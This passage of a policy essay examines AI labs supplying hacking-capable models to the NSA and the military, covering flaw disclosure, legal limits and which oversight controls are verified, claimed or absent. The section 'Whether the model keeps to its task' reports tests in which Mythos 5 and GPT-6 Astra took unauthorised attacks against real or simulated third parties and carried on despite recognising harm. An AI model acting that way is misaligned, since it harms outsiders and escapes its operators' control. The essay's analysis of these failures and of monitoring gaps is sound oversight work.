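Gold Eagle, which the White House set up by executive order, is a clearinghouse that checks reports of AI-discovered flaws, removes duplicates and helps to distribute patches. According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, the Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon manage it, and it notifies makers through a platform at Carnegie Mellon University. This should help with the backlog. But the NSA is part of the Pentagon, and its hackers would value a list of confirmed, unpatched flaws. Nothing suggests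 that they use Gold Eagle to find them, but a company that reports to it voluntarily should still ask who can read a report before the patch is out.

### EternalBlue

In the best-known case of a flaw kept secret, the NSA wrote an exploit, later known as EternalBlue, for the part of Windows that shares files over a network. It could take over a machine without a password. Ellen Nakashima and Craig Timberg reported in *The Washington Post* in May 2017 that the agency used it for more than five years. Officials discussed whether the flaw was dangerous enough to tell Microsoft about, but kept using the exploit because it produced so much intelligence.

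Someone then stole EternalBlue, an NSA tool for spying on adversaries. When the NSA learned of the theft, it warned Microsoft, which published a patch on 14 March 2017. A month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers put the exploit online. On 12 May, WannaCry, a program that used EternalBlue to spread by itself, began locking computers around the world and demanding ransom. Britain's National Audit Office found that it disrupted at least 81 of England's 236 health trusts. In June, NotPetya used the same exploit among other methods and did about $10 billion of damage, according to a White House estimate reported by Andy Greenberg in *Wired*. The American and British governments blamed two of America's adversaries for the attacks, North Korea for WannaCry and Russia's military for NotPetya.

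The White House released the charter that November amid concern over such losses (The Washington Times, 2017). Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator and a former head of the NSA's hacking unit, defended keeping some flaws. He argued that they can be used against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked" (National Cryptologic Foundation, *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight*, 2017). He accepted that the government must guard these flaws as carefully as the armed forces guard their weapons (SiliconANGLE, 2017).

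Joyce's argument has some force. A state that disclosed every flaw would see less of what hostile services are doing, and the Dutch operation shows the kind of intelligence it could lose. His defenders can add that Microsoft's patch had been available for two months when WannaCry struck. The Audit Office found that every infected health organisation was running Windows without the patch or a version too old to get regular patches. On this view, poor maintenance harmed the hospitals more than the NSA's secrecy did.

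Users had two months to install Microsoft's patch before WannaCry spread. If the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw at the start, they would have had about five years, and most of the vulnerable machines would have been patched or scrapped before anyone wrote WannaCry. The comparison with weapons also misses the most important difference, which is that a stolen exploit, unlike a stolen missile, can be copied and used by many people against every unpatched machine.

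### The chance that someone else finds the flaw

A secret flaw can also get out without a theft, if someone else discovers it independently. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, made this point in 2017 when it argued for frequent reviews: the longer an agency keeps a flaw, the likelier it is that others have it too. Let r be the chance that others find a given flaw within a year. The chance that nobody does is 1 − r for one year and (1 − r)^t for t years, so the chance that somebody does is

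1 − (1 − r)^t

Two studies from 2017 estimated r. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, examined a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits and found that outsiders had published the same flaws at a rate of 5.7 percent a year. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, counted duplicate reports among more than 4,300 flaws, mostly in browsers and Android phones, and estimated a rate of 15 to 20 percent.

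The studies measured different things. RAND could count only discoveries that became public, so it missed any that other spies kept secret. Herr, Schneier and Morris looked at popular software that companies pay people to search for flaws, where duplicates are more likely than in a program like Ferry. The 60 percent in the table is an assumption about how AI search might change the rate.

| Annual rate r | Found within 2 years | Found within 7 years | At least one of 10 kept flaws found within 2 years |
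|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND) | 11% | 34% | 69% |
| 20% (upper estimate of Herr, Schneier and Morris) | 36% | 79% | 99% |
| 60% (assumed, with AI search) | 84% | Over 99% | Nearly 100% |

At RAND's rate, if an agency keeps a single flaw secret for two years, probably nobody else will find it in that time. If the agency keeps ten, someone else will probably find at least one, assuming the discoveries are independent. At a rate of 60 percent a year, even the annual review is too slow. Joyce once spoke of reviewing flaws after six months, but by then the chance that someone else had found a given flaw would already be 37 percent.

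The formula leaves out theft. If thieves or leakers also had a hypothetical 5 percent chance each year of obtaining the flaw, the chance of losing control of it over five years would rise from 25 to 42 percent at RAND's rate. The formula also counts all discoverers alike. If a researcher finds the Ferry flaw and reports it, the NSA loses an entry point, but the hospitals benefit. The harm comes from discoverers who attack, and nobody knows what share they make up.

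### Has AI raised the rate?

No published study seems to have repeated the 2017 measurements for the period since Mythos, so the current rate has to be inferred. Emberson's count allows a rough estimate. Suppose that others' chance of finding a particular flaw rises in proportion to the number of serious flaws disclosed, and that this number is now 3.5 times what it was. RAND's 5.7 percent a year then becomes about 19 percent, and the 20 percent of Herr, Schneier and Morris becomes about 54 percent. (The calculation multiplies the underlying rate of discovery, which is why 20 percent does not become 70.) One record month is a weak basis for a trend, and Glasswing had a backlog to report. Still, the assumed 60 percent looks high but no longer implausible.

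Attackers' behaviour suggests a rise as well. CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* cites a Google report that estimates the mean time from a flaw's disclosure to its exploitation at minus seven days. On average, then, attackers start a week before the maker has a patch, so in many cases they must have found or bought the flaw themselves. The figure covers only exploited flaws, which are a minority. Federal News Network also reports that in May 2026 Google said it had high confidence that hackers had used an AI model to find and exploit a zero-day that bypassed two-factor login.

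Wider access should push the rate up further, because anyone could run the same search as the NSA once open-weight models reach a level similar to frontier models. ENISA (2026) expected this to happen within 9 to 12 months, longer than the 4 to 7 months that AISI measured.

The vendor behind the Federal News Network commentary also provides evidence on the other side. It says its team reproduced Mythos's findings in FreeBSD and in FFmpeg, a video program. That is weak evidence of rediscovery, because the team may have known where to look. But the team also found 12 flaws in the same code that it presents as additional to those findings. If Mythos searched that code thoroughly and missed them, two capable searchers can search the same program and find different flaws.

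Dan Geer, a security researcher, asked in a 2014 lecture whether flaws in software are sparse or dense. If they are sparse, different searchers keep finding the same ones, so a flaw doesn't stay secret for long, and each repair makes the program safer. If they are dense, a flaw may stay secret for years, and repairing it makes little difference because so many others remain. The objection to keeping any one flaw secret is then weaker, but so is the reason for keeping it, since an agency that can quickly find another way into a target's systems loses little by reporting the one it has.

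The chance that someone else will rediscover a flaw also depends on which model found it. Some 200 organisations use Mythos through Glasswing, and any of them could use it to find the same flaws that it finds for the NSA. Such flaws are probably much more likely to be rediscovered than those a human expert found by an unusual route. An agency that relies on a widely shared model should therefore expect the flaws it finds to stay secret for less time, and should disclose them sooner.

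All this applies to software that both sides use. If the NSA finds a flaw in a program that runs only in Russian air-defence stations, keeping it secret puts no American hospital at risk, and few outsiders will ever scan the code. In the Ferry case, however, the ministry and the hospitals run the same program. An agency that keeps the Ferry flaw secret for two years puts the hospitals' patients at risk. At the rates in the table, the chance that someone else finds the flaw in that time ranges from one in nine to five in six.

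## Checking who can limit, watch and stop the use

The NSA decides largely in secret whether to report the Ferry flaw or use it, and against whom. Others can influence the outcome only if they can limit what the model does, see what it is doing or stop it. For each control, an assessor should ask who holds it, what the holder can see, and whether anyone has used it, since an unused control may work but there is no evidence that it does.

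### Contract terms

In May 2026, US officials told The New York Times that Anthropic and the government were completing a classified contract for the NSA's use of Anthropic's models. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's reprint, *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), the contract left out the phrase "any lawful use" and included a clause to keep the model away from Americans' data. The White House wanted the contract to be a template for other companies. Its chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had meanwhile authorised the NSA to keep using an advanced Anthropic model despite the supply-chain risk designation.

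Anthropic thus seems to have got a limit from the NSA that it could not get from the Pentagon. But the agency gave up little by accepting it, because the law already bars the NSA from gathering intelligence inside the United States and restricts what it may collect on Americans abroad. The officials said this was why the spy agencies were comfortable with the limit. The reported terms do not protect the foreign ministry that uses Ferry. Read literally, they would stop the agency from using Mythos to sort any Americans' visa applications in the ministry's files, but nobody has published the wording.

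A lab can enforce a contract only if it learns that the customer has broken it. After the raid in Venezuela, an Anthropic executive asked Palantir whether the military had used Claude, which suggests that Anthropic could not see this for itself. No lab has publicly accused an American agency of violating its terms.

### Safeguards in the model

The lab has the most control over the safeguards it builds into its own product, but it removes many of them for vetted customers. Anthropic (2026) explains in the system card, its technical report on the models, that the public Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 are two configurations of the same model. Fable 5 has classifiers, programs that check requests and pass suspicious ones to a weaker model. Mythos 5 comes without them, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. OpenAI similarly gives approved testers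 a model trained to refuse less.

The only remaining control is the model's own training. The public does not know which requests the NSA's version still refuses. Refusals would also be a weak control on an agency, because its staff could reword the request or switch to another supplier's model.

### Logs and engineers

How much a lab can see of its model's use depends on where the model runs. DiMolfetta points out that "access" can mean that the NSA uses a service the company controls, installs a copy in a government environment, or receives a model to test the security of classified networks. A lab can read the logs on its own service, which is how Anthropic caught the hackers who misused Claude. On a classified network, the agency controls access to the logs. Those networks never connect to the public internet, and most of the agencies' classified models run on Amazon's government cloud.

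Labs are likely to find it harder to see how agencies use their models. Cyber Command and the NSA have a joint task force to bring commercial models onto their most highly classified networks, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*, citing Politico. Agencies can do some work on unclassified systems in the meantime, but former intelligence officials warned The New York Times that this could expose secrets. Labs therefore see less of the more sensitive work.

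An agency could give outsiders some assurance without revealing its targets. It could keep logs that operators can't alter, let inspectors from outside the hacking unit read them, and tell the lab only how often the model had touched a system that was not on the approved list. Anthropic accepted more intrusive scrutiny after its models broke into real organisations during tests. It signed an agreement for an independent investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement initially ran for eight weeks. No comparable arrangement for the NSA's use of Mythos is public.

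Engineers on site can see more than their employer can, but they see only what the agency shows them, and their clearance limits what they may pass on. An engineer who suspects abuse can use the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998, which lets contractors' employees take an urgent concern to an inspector general and from there to the intelligence committees in Congress. Anthropic's management might never learn of the complaint. The agency brings in such engineers to make the model useful, so supervising its use is at best a secondary duty. There is no public record of a lab's engineer refusing a task at an agency.

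### The June 2026 restrictions

Both the lab and the government can cut off access to a model. The government did so on 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Dario Amodei that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were now subject to export controls. Axios reports that the controls covered every location outside the United States and all foreign persons. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone, including its own foreign employees. TechSpot's *Anthropic's Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems in hours* reports that the company had 90 minutes' notice.

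The official reason was a jailbreak, a way of getting around Fable 5's classifiers. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and competes with it, had reported it to the Commerce Department. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and that rival models not under export controls had similar weaknesses. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who had reviewed the research, agreed with Anthropic.

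The order also cut off some NSA analysts' access to Mythos 5. Later in June, the Commerce Department restored access for a group of trusted partners, but did not specify how many or how it had chosen them. According to GovConWire, Lutnick said Anthropic had committed to developing standards and protocols for future releases. Kumari recounts that the government lifted the restrictions by 30 June, which cleared Fable 5 for wider release, while Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved American organisations. By August, the NSA's access was no longer affected.

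The shutdown is good evidence that Anthropic can switch off a model it hosts, everywhere and at short notice, but no evidence that it could stop a copy installed on a classified network. In the California lawsuit, the government largely stopped claiming that Anthropic could tamper with an installed copy. If Anthropic can't do that, it also can't disable a copy that an agency is abusing, though it could still withhold updates and recall its engineers.

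No lab is publicly known to have withdrawn a model from an American agency over misuse, and a threat to do so carries less weight as the NSA seeks access to "all" models. A national security directive from June encouraged agencies to buy from several suppliers so that they don't depend on one. That is sensible purchasing, but it also makes it easier for an agency to do without a lab that withdraws.

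### The NSA as customer and examiner

The government has other ways to limit what labs do. In April 2026, the White House rejected Anthropic's plan to offer Mythos to roughly 70 more companies. One reason, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, was concern that Anthropic had too little computing power to serve them without limiting the government's use. The decision delayed the companies' access to a tool that could have found flaws in their systems, partly to protect access for agencies such as the NSA.

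An executive order in June gave the NSA a formal role in testing. Developers can let the government examine a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The NSA's director decides which models qualify, in consultation with other offices. The order describes the arrangement as voluntary and rules out compulsory licensing. According to Semafor, the White House does not plan to publish the details of the testing framework it discussed with OpenAI and Anthropic, so outsiders can't tell which tests a model has to pass.

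Practice may be stricter than the order. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the NSA occasionally slows unreleased models and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. The article doesn't identify the models or its sources, so it is weaker evidence than the text of the order. It also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause that work, but it is unclear whether all of them did.

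The NSA is a reasonable examiner because few other organisations could recognise a dangerous result in codebreaking. But it is also a customer that wants powerful hacking models for its own use. A lab that insists on strict contract terms may face the same agency as examiner when it wants to release its next product. There is no public evidence that the NSA has used its position in this way, but the lab has to consider the possibility. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a civilian body, also tests what models can do, but it doesn't examine how the NSA uses them. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access* reports that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, often of versions with reduced safeguards.

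### American law on government hacking

American law treats the same intrusion differently depending on its purpose and who carries it out. Lawyers distinguish between operations under Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which governs the armed forces, and Title 50, which covers intelligence.

If the NSA copies mail from the ministry's Ferry server, it is collecting foreign intelligence. Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, authorises this and requires special procedures for information about Americans. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 requires court approval for much surveillance inside the United States, but reading foreigners' mail on a server abroad generally needs no court order.

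If Cyber Command shuts the server down, it is conducting a military operation. Section 394 of Title 10 affirms the defense secretary's authority to do this, even in secret and short of war. NSPM-13, a classified presidential directive from 2018, allowed the president to delegate approval of some operations to the secretary. Under section 395, the secretary must notify the congressional defense committees in writing within 48 hours of a "sensitive" military cyber operation.

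If the CIA shuts down the ministry's server and the government means to hide its role, the operation is normally a covert action, which the president must approve in a written finding and report to the intelligence committees. Traditional military activities are exempt from this requirement, and section 394 puts secret military cyber operations in that category. The president would therefore not have to sign a finding if the military secretly shut down the same server.

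The same officer heads the NSA and Cyber Command, and can oversee an intrusion that begins as espionage and continues as a military operation. A lab that wants to allow one but not the other should name the permitted effects in the contract, as well as the customer. For example, the contract could allow copying data but not altering or deleting it.

### Lawyers, Congress and courts

The agency's own lawyers are the closest legal control because they can see the target and the plan before an operation starts. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said that people would always "double-, triple-check" the models' output and the agency's use of the technology for compliance with the law. That commitment comes from a named official, but it covers only compliance with the law as the agency interprets it. The lawyers also work for the people they check. In February 2025, Hegseth removed the top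 uniformed lawyers of the Army and Air Force.

Congress learns less about the use, and learns it later. Its committees receive classified reports and can withhold money. For example, the White House needed congressional approval for the $9 billion it requested to buy advanced chips for the spy agencies. But members often push for the agencies to get more capability. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for the agencies to lack early access to models useful for hacking and defence, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026).

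Private briefings are also an unreliable way to inform overseers. Defense One reports that after Senator Warner repeated General Rudd's remarks on Mythos, a US official told The Economist's defence editor that Warner had misunderstood them. The public can't tell whether a leading member of the Senate Intelligence Committee misunderstood the head of the NSA about a test on classified systems, or an anonymous official was playing the result down.

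Thubron's *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test* reports that after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, members of both parties introduced a bill to give the government an AI "kill switch". As described, the bill would strengthen the government's control over labs but would not address the government's own use of their models.

Courts have restrained the government in disputes with companies, as in Anthropic's victory in California. PULSE's *N.S.A. Lost Access to Powerful A.I. Model Amid Anthropic Dispute* (2026), an automated summary of headlines, also lists lawsuits by Anthropic customers, legal technology firms that lost access to its models in June. The foreign ministry has no such remedy. Even Americans who suspect surveillance struggle to get a hearing. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge because the plaintiffs could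 not show that the government's interception of their messages was certainly impending.

A democracy could do more to check hacking plans before they are carried out. In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 generally requires a warrant when an intelligence agency hacks from British soil, even if the target is abroad. A minister issues the warrant and a judicial commissioner has to approve it. This gives someone outside the agency a chance to stop the plan, though it doesn't give the foreign ministry a say.

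### The main limits in international law

The United Nations Charter forbids states from using force against one another, except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorisation. Most governments that have taken a position think the ban covers cyber operations with effects like those of a conventional attack, such as making a dam flood a town. A separate rule forbids states from coercing one another in matters each is free to decide for itself, such as its elections.

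Reading a ministry's mail usually violates neither rule. *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a guide by legal experts to how international law applies to cyber operations, concludes that peacetime espionage is not unlawful in itself, although the way a state carries it out may be. Governments disagree about whether merely entering a foreign state's server violates its sovereignty. Jeremy Wright, then Britain's attorney general, argued in 2018 that current law contained no specific sovereignty rule for cyber operations. France took the opposite view in 2019.

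In wartime, armed forces may not direct attacks at civilians, and hospitals have special protection. If Cyber Command wanted to disable a military supply office that shared a Ferry server with a hospital, it would first have to consider the harm to patients. In 2015, a UN group of government experts agreed on a voluntary peacetime norm that states should not knowingly damage critical infrastructure that serves the public.

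When a company's employee breaks into a server on a state's instructions, the state is responsible under international law, but foreign prosecutors can still charge the employee. In April 2025, police in the Chinese city of Harbin put three people they called NSA operatives on a wanted list over cyberattacks on the Asian Winter Games. An AI lab's engineer who repaired an exploit while working inside the NSA could end up on a similar list. These legal limits work only if a foreign government discovers the intrusion, identifies who was behind it and is strong enough to respond.

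### Whether the model keeps to its task

All these controls depend on the model doing what its operator authorised, so its reliability is also a control. Tests in 2026 gave reason to doubt that reliability.

Mythos 5's attempt to get malicious code into a real GitHub project came in an AISI experiment that ran one cyber challenge 122 times with several models. In ten of those runs, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 went outside its task in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21 percent, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026). That leaves one such run among the other models' 79.

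Anthropic then replayed the GitHub incident from different points in the record to find out what would have stopped the model. From a point just before the attack, Mythos 5 went ahead in 83 percent of replays. The rate fell to 13 percent when researchers edited its working notes to warn that real people might be harmed. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2 percent of replays, and in 5 percent when it had explicit evidence that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic calls this "momentum". The model's own progress notes made the plan look as if someone had already approved it. AISI also found that the model often acknowledged the harm and carried on.

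Anyone who supervises such a model needs a way to cut its connection. A clear warning at the start may prevent most violations, but a supervisor who notices a problem halfway through can't rely on telling the model to reconsider.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did something similar in simulation. AISI tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. In 29.2 percent of runs, the model completed an unrequested attack on a supplier outside its assigned target, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Astra's rate can't be compared directly with the 21 percent for Mythos 5, because Mythos 5 acted on the live internet.

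### What tests without safeguards can show about an agency

Neither percentage estimates how often a model would misbehave at the NSA. AISI switched off the safeguards to measure the most the models could do. It also gave Mythos 5 an open internet connection, and the model turned to GitHub only after the intended methods had failed. AISI has since added live monitoring, stricter internet controls and a check that each challenge can be solved in the intended way. It says the test conditions do not reflect how customers use Mythos 5.

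Still, the tests are more relevant to an agency than to an ordinary customer. Anthropic says the safeguards on its general-release models would have flagged the behaviour, but vetted users get Mythos 5 without those classifiers. An agency may also connect the model to real networks, and a well-defended ministry is the kind of target where the intended methods fail. If the model couldn't get into the ministry's server and instead broke into the small company that maintains it, in a third country allied with the United States, the agency would have attacked an ally's business without deciding to.

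The agency wants the model to act against real targets, so training it to stop whenever it meets a real person would not solve the agency's problem. The model has to tell authorised targets from unauthorised ones, often with incomplete information about who owns a machine. The tests did not directly measure this ability. An agency could measure it by running the model in a realistic simulation under the agency's own limits, and a lab could make supply conditional on the results.

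### Human checks at Army Cyber Command

Army Cyber Command is unusually open about how it supervises such systems. In October 2026 its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said it was building a workforce of AI agents to run, defend and attack networks. The project began in April with a few roles. For each task, staff ask whether the agent can act alone or a person should check its work, and they give it more independence as it proves reliable. MeriTalk quotes Eubank as saying, "All work right now is safeguarded with a human in the loop."

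That is a stronger commitment than Kosiba's, which concerned compliance with the law, not control over each step. But "right now" is an important qualification, because the command expects to relax the rule. Eubank also said that every team of agents checks in with its human team daily. A daily review can only correct mistakes after they happen. The AISI incident took place between 25 and 28 July. Staff noticed it only on the last day and then contained it within about an hour.

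Approving each risky step beforehand is better than reviewing the logs afterward. Suppose a model strays from its task in 1 run out of 100. The chance that it does so at least once in 100 runs is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63 percent. If a reviewer stops nine out of ten such attempts beforehand, the chance that at least one succeeds falls to about 10 percent. If the reviewer only reads the logs the next morning, it stays at 63 percent. The reviewer's workload also matters, because someone who approves hundreds of steps an hour will soon approve them without reading.

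### How sellers of intrusion tools compare

Governments have bought hacking tools from private companies for years, so there are already standards for such sales. Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to address the spread and irresponsible use of commercial hacking tools. The United States joined the first declaration, which is based on the principles of accountability, precision, oversight and transparency. In April 2025, a group of states endorsed a voluntary code of practice that covers governments as both regulators and customers.

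The declaration defines commercial intrusion capabilities broadly enough that a model trained to write exploits arguably qualifies. The labs have a mixed record on its principles. OpenAI vets its customers and publishes how often its models comply with sensitive requests, which is more than most spyware companies have disclosed. Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra have poor results on precision, which means avoiding unintended consequences. A lab whose model runs on a classified network may be in a worse position to provide oversight than a spyware seller.

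Witnesses for NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus spyware, testified that the company had disconnected ten government customers for abuse, TechCrunch reported in November 2024. The testimony came in a lawsuit over attacks on WhatsApp users. NSO could disconnect customers because it kept a connection to the product. It still sold to governments that spied on journalists, so being able to cut off a customer does not guarantee that a company will do so in time.

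Paragon, another spyware company, told the Israeli newspaper *Haaretz* in June 2025 that it had offered Italy a way to check whether someone had used its product against a journalist. Paragon said the Italian authorities declined and it then ended the contracts. Italian officials disputed that version. Anthropic or OpenAI could ask an agency for a similar right to check after a credible complaint, and promise in advance to end the contract if the agency refused a check.

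Export rules are less useful here because they govern what leaves a country, not what an American lab sells to the NSA. The Wassenaar Arrangement, under which more than 40 states coordinate export controls, has covered certain intrusion tools since 2013. It applies to products specially designed to create, control or deliver intrusion software, with exceptions for disclosing flaws and responding to attacks. A general model probably falls outside that definition, but a model trained specifically to build exploits is a less clear-cut case. The United States can also act against a particular company, as it did when it put NSO on a trade blacklist in 2021, or against particular models, as it did with Anthropic's in June 2026.

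### Whether the new auditors would see government work

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, signed a White House accord on advanced AI. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

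Such an auditor could examine how a lab decides which agencies to supply and whether anyone on the board reviews the decision. But an auditor needs a security clearance and the agency's permission to read a classified contract or the logs of an operation. Neither the companies nor the government has publicly promised such access. The outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit face the same obstacle. There is also no obvious independent official who could do the checking instead. Jay Clayton, who leads the administration's AI task force, also oversees the NSA as Director of National Intelligence.

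A lab could make the audit more useful by having auditors with security clearance report publicly on whether the contract limits the permitted effects, whether someone outside the hacking unit reads the logs, and whether the lab has ever raised an objection. Answering these questions would not reveal any targets.

### A checklist of controls

In the table, "verified" means public evidence shows the control has worked. "Claimed" means a law, company, official or anonymous source provides for or describes the control, but nobody has publicly shown it working on this use. "Absent" means there is no public evidence of the control, or the evidence shows it missing or failing. The marks describe the public record in early December 2026, and classified documents could change several of them.

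| Control | Who holds it | Anthropic and the NSA | OpenAI and the military | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract bars domestic surveillance | Lab and agency | Claimed | Claimed | Anonymous officials on the NSA; OpenAI's own statement |
| Contract limits foreign targets or effects | Lab and agency | Absent | Absent | No such term is public |
| Safeguards outside the model | Lab | Absent | Claimed | Mythos 5 comes without classifiers; OpenAI denies supplying "guardrails off" models |
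| Model keeps to its task | Lab, through training | Absent | Absent | Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra both failed in tests |
| Outsiders can read the logs | Agency | Absent | Absent | OpenAI's contract has an oversight section, but its text is blacked out |
| Engineers on site can object | Lab's staff | Claimed | Claimed | No objection is on record |
| Lab can switch off a hosted model | Lab | Verified | Claimed | Anthropic's shutdown in June |
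| Lab can switch off an installed copy | Nobody outside the agency | Absent | Absent | The government's position in the California case on Claude; nothing public on OpenAI |
| Government can stop a lab's model | Commerce Department | Verified | Claimed | The June restrictions applied only to Anthropic |
| A person checks the model's work | Agency | Claimed | Claimed | Kosiba for the NSA; Eubank for Army Cyber Command, without naming a supplier |
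| Lawyers review operations | Agency | Claimed | Claimed | Kosiba for the NSA; military rules |
| Congress receives reports | Committees | Claimed | Claimed | Required by law; no public account of operations that used these models |
| A court approves foreign hacking | Nobody | Absent | Absent | American law generally requires no order |
| Auditors see classified work | Nobody | Absent | Absent | No public promise of clearances or access |

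## Judging whether the supply weakens the lab's calls for restraint

Outsiders can check little of what an agency does with a lab's model, so they mostly have to decide how far to believe the lab. Whether the lab's facts are right is a separate question from what its motives are, and critics confuse the two when they argue that a company that arms hackers has lost the standing to ask others to slow down.

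Anthropic's warning that its models can break into well-defended systems is a factual claim, and supplying those models doesn't make it false. The NSA's interest makes the claim more credible, because the agency employs expert hackers and went to some trouble to keep Mythos.

Motives matter more when Anthropic proposes limits for the whole industry, because the company would help write the rules and later have to follow them. A listener needs to know whether Anthropic would still want the limits if they hurt its business. Its warnings are poor evidence that it would, because an essay on how well a model hacks also advertises the model to anyone who wants to hack.

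A lab that works with intelligence agencies may learn things about the dangers it warns about that its competitors don't know. But its engineers can't publish what they see on classified networks, so this knowledge does little to strengthen its public warnings.

### Why a refusal is better evidence than an essay

Economists call an action a costly signal if it would be too burdensome for most people who were only pretending. In "Job Market Signaling" (1973), Michael Spence argued that a degree can show employers that someone is able even if the course taught nothing useful, because less able people find it harder to finish. James Fearon applied the idea to states in "Signaling Foreign Policy Interests" (1997), distinguishing sinking costs, such as paying to mobilise troops, from tying one's hands with a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break.

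A lab gives up revenue as soon as it turns down a contract, but publishing a pledge constrains it only if breaking the pledge would hurt. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, and in July the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still ranked it first of nine companies. The index's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened similar pledges. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) takes this as a sign that voluntary safety rules are eroding before governments have a lasting replacement.

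Refusing a valuable contract can be much stronger evidence that a lab sincerely wants restraint than writing an essay calling for it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a listener thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a lab is sincere. If 95 percent of sincere labs and 80 percent of insincere ones would write such an essay, reading it raises that chance only to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.80), or 54 percent. If 60 percent of sincere labs but only 10 percent of insincere ones would refuse the contract, a refusal raises the chance from 50 to 86 percent.

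The listener then learns that the lab also supplies attack tools to its government's spy agencies. If 90 percent of insincere labs would do that, and 70 percent of sincere labs would too because they want democracies to stay ahead, the estimated chance that the lab is sincere drops from 86 to 82 percent. If only 20 percent of sincere labs would do it, the estimate drops to 57 percent. Anthropic's admirers and critics can therefore agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether a lab that truly feared AI would supply attack tools to the NSA.

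### What the labs gave up and what they gained

Anthropic's refusal to drop its last two limits for the Pentagon is its most expensive signal of restraint. The contract was worth at most $200 million over two years, which is less than 1 percent a year of the $14 billion in annualised revenue that Anthropic reported in February 2026. The larger risk was being blacklisted, a threat Amodei knew about when he refused. Anthropic also benefited from the refusal when Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store that weekend. That benefit only slightly weakens the signal, unless Anthropic expected it.

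A lab's sacrifice is evidence only that it cares about what the sacrifice was for. The refusal shows that Anthropic cares about domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but it doesn't show that the company would give up revenue to slow AI development. Holding back its Mythos-class models for months is better evidence of that, although it delayed their release rather than their development.

Anthropic's largest known sacrifice of ordinary business was cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. By its own account, which the Future of Life Institute cites, this cost it several hundred million dollars. That is convincing evidence that it opposes Beijing, and it won't make Beijing more inclined to trust its proposals.

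Anthropic's planned share sale makes its calls for restraint harder to judge. A Reuters report from June 2026, carried in The Standard's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, AP reports*, called the company "IPO-bound". A frank warning in a prospectus may put off investors, so it seems to go against the company's interest. But it also protects Anthropic from lawsuits, because American securities law penalises companies that hide important risks. After a listing, shareholders who bought in expecting rapid growth may oppose a pause. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors can weigh the public interest against profit. Whether they do so when the share price is falling would be a good test of their sincerity.

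Spending on defence is another possible signal. Anthropic (2026) launched its Cyber Mission in October 2026. The programme gives open-source projects regular free scans by the company's strongest models and sends engineers to help protect power grids, water systems and transport networks. The company admitted that Project Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. An assessor weighing this signal would need to compare the cost of the scans and engineers with what Anthropic earns from intelligence agencies. The programme may also bring in paying customers.

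OpenAI gave up much less, because it accepted the Pentagon's classified work. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its robotics work, resigned in March and said the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons had deserved more deliberation. OpenAI therefore lost some goodwill over the deal, but it accepted that loss to win the contract, so the loss is not evidence of restraint.

### Whether a supplier gains influence

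Defenders of supply say that a lab that works with the government can influence what the government does. In some cases an agency has accepted a lab's terms. In others, most recently with OpenAI, the government has changed a lab's plans. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the company at first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the US government had asked for time to assess it.

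| Date in 2026 | Who gave way | What changed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| By February | Anthropic | Agreed to drop all but two limits on military use | Court order |
| After 28 February | Pentagon | Accepted a ban on intentional domestic surveillance in OpenAI's deal | Company statement, in Future of Life Institute |
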